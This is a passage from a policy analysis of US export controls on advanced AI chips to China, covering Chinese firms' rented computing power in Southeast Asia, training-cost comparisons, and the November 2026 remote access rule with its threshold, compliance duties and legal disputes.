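Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied whether programmers responded to four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and the revision of December 2024. They counted how often people copied, or "forked", software projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, in the weeks around each event. For language-model projects, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the series they associate with China and by 0.012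 in the American one. They compared the two countries, and language-model projects with other software, to remove trends that affected everyone equally.

The design can show that activity rose around the events, but not that the rules caused the rise, because other things happened in the same weeks. For example, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the month of the last event. The study also infers a programmer's country from the time of day, assigning all activity up to hour 17 to China. If the hours are in Universal Time, that includes most of the European working day. Copying a project also does not mean that someone trained a large model on it.

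Jin and colleagues also counted research papers on saving computing power, and found that China's output grew relative to America's after 2022. They measured the difference in the number of papers, which would also grow if Chinese AI research expanded in every area. The result is therefore only weak evidence that researchers turned to efficiency, and it doesn't show how far training costs fell.

The study cites earlier work by Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) on how restrictions affect companies' own technology, and summarises it as evidence that restrictions appear to have spurred substitution and self-reliance in China. A country can replace more foreign technology and still pay more for each unit of computing. Separating the effect on substitution from the effect on cost would require cost data from developers facing different restrictions, and smuggling and rented chips make even that comparison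 less clear.

### Subsidies and self-sufficiency

Subsidies can reduce what a developer pays without reducing what the training run costs the country. IFP assumes $15 billion of Chinese subsidies in its H200 forecast. If computing power costs 2.3 times as much on 910C clusters as on B300s, that sum would cover the full premium on computing power that would cost about $11 billion to $12 billion on B300s.

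Cheap electricity helps much less. Energy is about 12% of the cost of a 910C cluster on the earlier assumptions, so halving the price of electricity would save 6%, too little to make up for slow chips or software failures. Government support for chip supply may matter more in the long run. Chan reports that the government is helping Chinese companies develop their own chipmaking machines, and that SMIC has begun testing a domestic deep ultraviolet machine, an older type.

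Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. The controls gave Huawei customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and pushed AI laboratories to help fix Huawei's software. But China had been building chip companies since the 1990s and set out in 2014 to lead the industry by 2030, so some of this effort would have happened anyway.

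McGuire and IFP reply, as IFP did over the B30A, that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. The disagreement is partly about which controls each side means. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many Huawei can make. Combining a ban on finished chips with weak controls on equipment therefore does the most to encourage Chinese chipmakers.

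New chips will soon test both positions. In late 2025, McGuire and IFP expected Huawei to have no chip that matches the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now promises the Ascend 960DT from the first quarter of 2027, according to Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026). If the chip meets its specifications and Huawei can get enough memory for it, the most a licence can add to the cost of training will fall.

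## 2025 to December 2026: rented chips in third countries and the remote access rule

A Chinese developer who finds Huawei's chips too slow and smuggled chips too expensive can rent Nvidia's newest chips in another country. Until November 2026, American rules appeared to allow this, and the developer could pay the ordinary market rate. The remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence once a data centre outside the United States gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 757 H200s provide. The example run would take six years on that many H200s.

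### Why training moved abroad

The 2023 rule also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so those companies could not get around the controls by buying chips through one. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026 because its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left the point in doubt.

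BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity falls outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to its customer, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. A Malaysian company could buy B300s without a licence and rent them to ByteDance. The October 2023 rule did require a licence for chips sold "for an entity" headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not specify whether this covered a foreign company that bought chips to rent to Chinese customers.

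Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips on to China, but renting seemed to achieve much the same result legally. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report, mentions that Malaysia also offered fairly cheap electricity and good connections to undersea cables. Sixteen of the country's 27 new data centres are in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

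### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, three in Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur, and ByteDance uses capacity in Johor, according to the Deutsche Welle report. *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have used data centres in Thailand and Malaysia to train AI models. These accounts identify the tenants and locations but not the number of chips, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands per data centre.

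Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). That sum would buy 160,000 H100s at $30,000 each, including a share of the server, or about 70,000 B300s at $550,000 per eight-chip server. Either fleet could finish the example run in about ten days. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, and its purchases do not show who rented the machines.

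The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's total computing power by the end of the year, and 31% by the end of 2027. It placed about three-quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia.

The estimate depends on two uncertain quantities. Rental contracts are private, so analysts have to infer how much Chinese companies rent. The domestic total includes smuggled chips and Huawei's output, and estimates of both vary widely. If the domestic total were 20% smaller than IFP assumed, the rented share would be 28%. IFP also argues for tighter controls, which gives it a reason to draw attention to a loophole. Its figure covers all computing power, including chips that run finished models or recommend videos, so the rented share of computing power used for training could be higher or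 lower.

### Applications for 1.1 million chips

ByteDance and Alibaba also sought more than 1.1 million AI chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand through the licensing system. BIS refused the applications, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news aggregator's article on the licence records that Congress released in November. The 1.1 million figure is less well supported than the 879,868 approvals for China, which several outlets reported.

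If this is right, BIS refused more chips for Southeast Asia than it approved for China. If all the refused chips had been H200s, they could have finished the example run in a day and a half.

The refusals follow from the January 2026 rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. ByteDance could therefore get approval for about 150,000 chips in China but none in Johor. For ten months, though, the refusals did little to keep it from using chips in Johor, because it could rent them from a Malaysian company. They mainly affected who owned the machines and earned the rental margin.

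### What a rented run costs

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, do 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the example run needs about 16 million chip-hours on them. At the B200's index rate of $3.68 an hour in April 2026, the run costs $58 million. At about $5.16 an hour, the cloud price IFP used for a B300 in late 2025, it costs $82 million. The table compares this with the options inside China, using the estimates from earlier sections.

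| Where the run takes place | Chips | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | Rented B200s or B300s | $58 million to $82 million |
| China | Licensed H200s, if the buyer pays the tariff | $83 million to $88 million |
| China | Huawei 910Cs | $115 million, with a range of $90 million to $220 million |
| China | H20s | $210 million to $240 million |
| China | Smuggled B300s at October 2026 prices | $215 million |

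The rental figure includes the operator's margin. The other figures spread the purchase price over four years of continuous use, so a developer who bought chips for a single run would pay far more. Renting was therefore the cheapest way for a Chinese developer to train a large model, even before counting the permits and shipping delays that kept most H200s out of China.

Operators could have charged Chinese tenants nearly twice the index rate before training in China on 910Cs became cheaper. At about $7.25 an hour, the rented run would cost $115 million, the same as on 910Cs. Competition between operators would have kept rents below that level.

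Distance adds little time or cost to a training run, because the chips exchange data constantly with each other but rarely with anyone outside the building. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, about what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, take up roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes a token. A 10-gigabit-per-second line would send that abroad in 13 hours, and at an assumed 10 cents a gigabyte the transfer would cost $6,000. Sending home a finished model the size of V3, at one byte per parameter, would take nine minutes. Video takes up more space, and a petabyte of it would take nine days to send.

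The length of the lease matters more. Finishing the example run in 83 days takes about 8,000 Blackwell chips. If the operator insists on a one-year contract, the developer commits to about $258 million at the index rate but uses only 23% of the hours for the run. The developer then needs other work to fill the remaining hours, such as experiments or running finished models. Large companies like ByteDance have plenty of both, while a start-up might have to sublet the unused hours.

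A tenant also risks losing the chips partway through training. It can save the partly trained model and move it quickly, but it then has to find another 8,000 chips in one place. The risk of losing chips grew during 2026. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to lock in capacity at overseas data centres before Washington acted.

### The remote access rule

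BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while BIS collects comments. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers to a data centre if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Officials add up the TPP of all the chips that restricted companies can use. They review applications case by case, and sellers cannot use the usual licence exceptions.

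The provision applies in every country except the United States. Its text does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in Virginia, for example, because those chips have not left the country, as National Law Review points out.

**Linked data centres.** BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough for sites to be counted together.

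A company that sells servers to a data centre must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. When a shipment needs no licence, the seller must still warn the recipient that a later change of use might require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

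The checks have to go beyond the customer that signs the lease, because the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Singaporean laboratory with no Chinese owners could therefore trigger the licence requirement through its clients. A data centre in Frankfurt that rents to the laboratory would have to ask what it does with its models.

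**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed for computing power that a data centre provides only for a commercial recommender system (software that ranks or suggests products or content), if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content. It could be valuable to ByteDance because TikTok depends on recommendations, but the same chips can also train a language model, and operators have limited ways to see which job a tenant is running. The law firm Katten points out in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule's introduction conflicts with its legal text. According to the introduction, operators that serve recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises them to check before relying on the exemption.

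A data centre that already provided restricted companies with more than the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or it may lose access to future chips. A decision can take 90 days or more, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time. A tenant that started the example run on 8,000 B300s on 19 November could finish it about a week before the deadline.

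Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers chips more likely to reach restricted buyers through these countries than through others. Officials review applications case by case and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Department can add countries later. BIS left out Norway and South Africa, which The Information had earlier reported would be on the list.

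The requirement does not apply to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers must instead report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report includes the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026).

The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Further changes make it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it, but they also affect some designers with no connection to China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli companies cannot qualify as "authorized" designers of advanced chips and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

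### What 12 million TPP allows

National Law Review calculated how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold. A data centre can rent at most one fewer than that to restricted companies without a licence. The running times in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic at 35% of peak.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips under the threshold | Total 16-bit speed (H200s = 100) | Total 8-bit speed (H200s = 100) | Example run |
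|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 100 | 100 | 6.0 years |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 111 | 100 | 5.4 years |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 74 | 67 | 8.2 years |

The newest chip, the B300, gives the least training within the limit because its TPP reflects its speed in 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic its TPP would be 36,000, two-thirds of the official figure, so 222 B300s provide a third less 8-bit computing power than 757 H200s. The Center for Strategic and International Studies used about 60,000 TPP for the GB300, a faster version, which would cut the limit to 200 chips. The GB300 is also faster in 8-bit arithmetic, so the shortfall would still be about a third.

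If a developer learned to train in 4-bit arithmetic, the ranking would reverse, because 222 B300s would then do twice the work of 757 H200s. With commonly used training methods, a tenant near the threshold is better off with B200s.

Smaller runs remain possible. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take about five months on 757 H200s, or seven and a half months on 222 B300s. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 an hour for an H100, the rent would be about $6.6 million. But the largest runs have kept growing since V3 came out in December 2024, and the threshold does not rise over time.

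Several tenants may also have to share the limit. On WilmerHale's reading, BIS counts the total computing power that all restricted companies receive at a data centre, so ten Chinese start-ups at the same site would have about 75 H200s each.

A large developer could still rent 757 H200s at each of several unconnected data centres and run a separate experiment or fine-tuning job at each one. BIS would have no reason to add the sites together. The developer could not easily use them all for one large run, because that would require a fast connection between the sites, which would probably make them linked data centres. The rule therefore restricts long pre-training runs much more than research.

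The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The servers for 757 H200s draw about 1 megawatt before cooling, and those for 222 B300s draw less than half a megawatt.

### Operators and developers in the five countries

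The rule raises costs for operators in Southeast Asia and Brazil in different ways, depending on whether they lose tenants, have to check tenants or want to buy more chips.

An operator that depended on Chinese tenants has the most to lose. On the earlier assumptions, owning a B300 costs about $3.05 an hour, nearly all of which is due whether or not anyone uses the chip. If half the chips sit idle, the cost of each rented hour rises to about $5.90. The operator would lose less by lowering its rent than by leaving chips idle, so a Malaysian university or start-up might briefly pay less for computing power than before. The discount may be small, because demand elsewhere was strong enough to leave Nvidia with a backlog of orders.

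Customer checks cost more per chip at small sites. Assuming lawyers, auditors and software for tracking tenants cost $1 million a year, they add 11 cents an hour to each chip at a site with 1,000 chips, and a third of a cent at a site with 35,000. Katten recommends that operators ban Chinese use and resale in their contracts, reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate, and keep a running total of each customer's computing power across linked sites.

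Katten also advises lenders to tighten their terms, for example by adding a right to declare a default when an operator breaks export rules. An operator with an uncertain client list may then pay more to borrow, though this would probably add only a few cents an hour, as in the Gulf example.

The licence for new chips matters most to operators that want to expand. As in the Gulf, the direct cost of waiting is modest, but an operator without a licence cannot promise a delivery date, and a customer who needs 8,000 chips by March will choose an operator that can. An operator left with H200s while its competitors install B300s pays about 1.5 times as much for the same computing power.

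American companies such as Amazon and Oracle can bring B300s into Johor without a licence as long as their suppliers file the monthly reports, while a Malaysian company building there has to apply for one. The exemption covers developers as well as operators, so the Malaysian branch of an American laboratory can also import chips without a licence.

A local developer can now get new chips most easily by renting them from an American company or going abroad. Neither option needs a licence if the developer has no restricted owners or clients, so the developer's cost multiple should stay close to 1 while the market is competitive. If fewer local operators can expand, American companies can charge more. An extra 50 cents an hour on Blackwell chips would add about $8 million to the cost of the example run. A developer that needs to keep its data on locally owned machines has fewer choices and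 would probably pay more.

American ownership helps an operator import chips but does not let it rent more of them to Chinese customers. WilmerHale found no exemption for American companies in the final provision on remote access, although The Information had reported before BIS published the rule that it would exempt American-run data centres that blocked users in embargoed countries. An American cloud company in Johor therefore needs a licence to rent ByteDance more than the threshold, just as a Malaysian company does.

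Operators may also build elsewhere. A data centre in Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers without a licence. But BIS may add more countries to the list, which makes this option less safe, especially in places that already attract Chinese tenants.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS has clear authority over chip exports, including exports to buyers who will use the chips in a way it prohibits. The new control is strongest when an American company ships servers to a data centre knowing that a Chinese tenant plans to rent them. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

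The argument is harder to make for chips that are already abroad. When an operator in Johor signs a contract with a Chinese tenant, no chip moves and there may be no American company involved. BIS treats the change in use as a transfer within the country that needs a licence. WilmerHale thinks this comes close to regulating a foreign company's service, contrary to BIS's earlier advice. It also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

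BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the agency's powers to cover access to AI chips through cloud services. The bill has some support in both parties but had not become law when the rule came out. An operator challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS would not have asked for a power it already had. BIS could reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm their authority in order to avoid such lawsuits.

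BIS's claims about past rentals are the most contentious part. In the introduction to the rule, BIS says the 2023 controls have always required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly, or was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

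On BIS's reading, an operator that rented 60% of its chips to ByteDance in 2025 may have broken the law, even though BIS's advice on cloud services suggested otherwise. The 50% test also catches some data centres far below the new threshold. A site with 100 H200s that rents 60 of them to a Chinese company provides less than 1 million TPP, but the test still applies because the tenant is its primary user. BIS's reading also creates a legal cost for operators that have already ended their Chinese contracts, since they could be penalised for reporting a past deal and face a larger penalty for not reporting it.

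BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. This matters to applicants because BIS handles their licences, and its officials could be more lenient than the agencies that wrote it.

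### Responses from industry and governments

Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. As with the H200, the strength of that argument depends on how many Chinese companies could switch to Huawei, which is short of chips and memory.

The week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records could help Malaysian operators get licences, because BIS considers how well each country controls its exports. They would also make it easier to spot a company that had imported more chips than its power use could account for.

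The five governments have a further reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The department could also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. For a country like Malaysia or Thailand, trade restrictions could cost far more than the rent from Chinese tenants.

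Washington announced the rule during talks between Trump and Xi Jinping on the sidelines of the APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific Rim leaders. Chinese companies' access to rented chips may therefore depend partly on wider negotiations between the US and China.

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests they focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. The deadline for existing rentals falls four weeks later, so operators may have to decide whether to end their Chinese contracts before they know if BIS will change the threshold or the way it adds up data centres.
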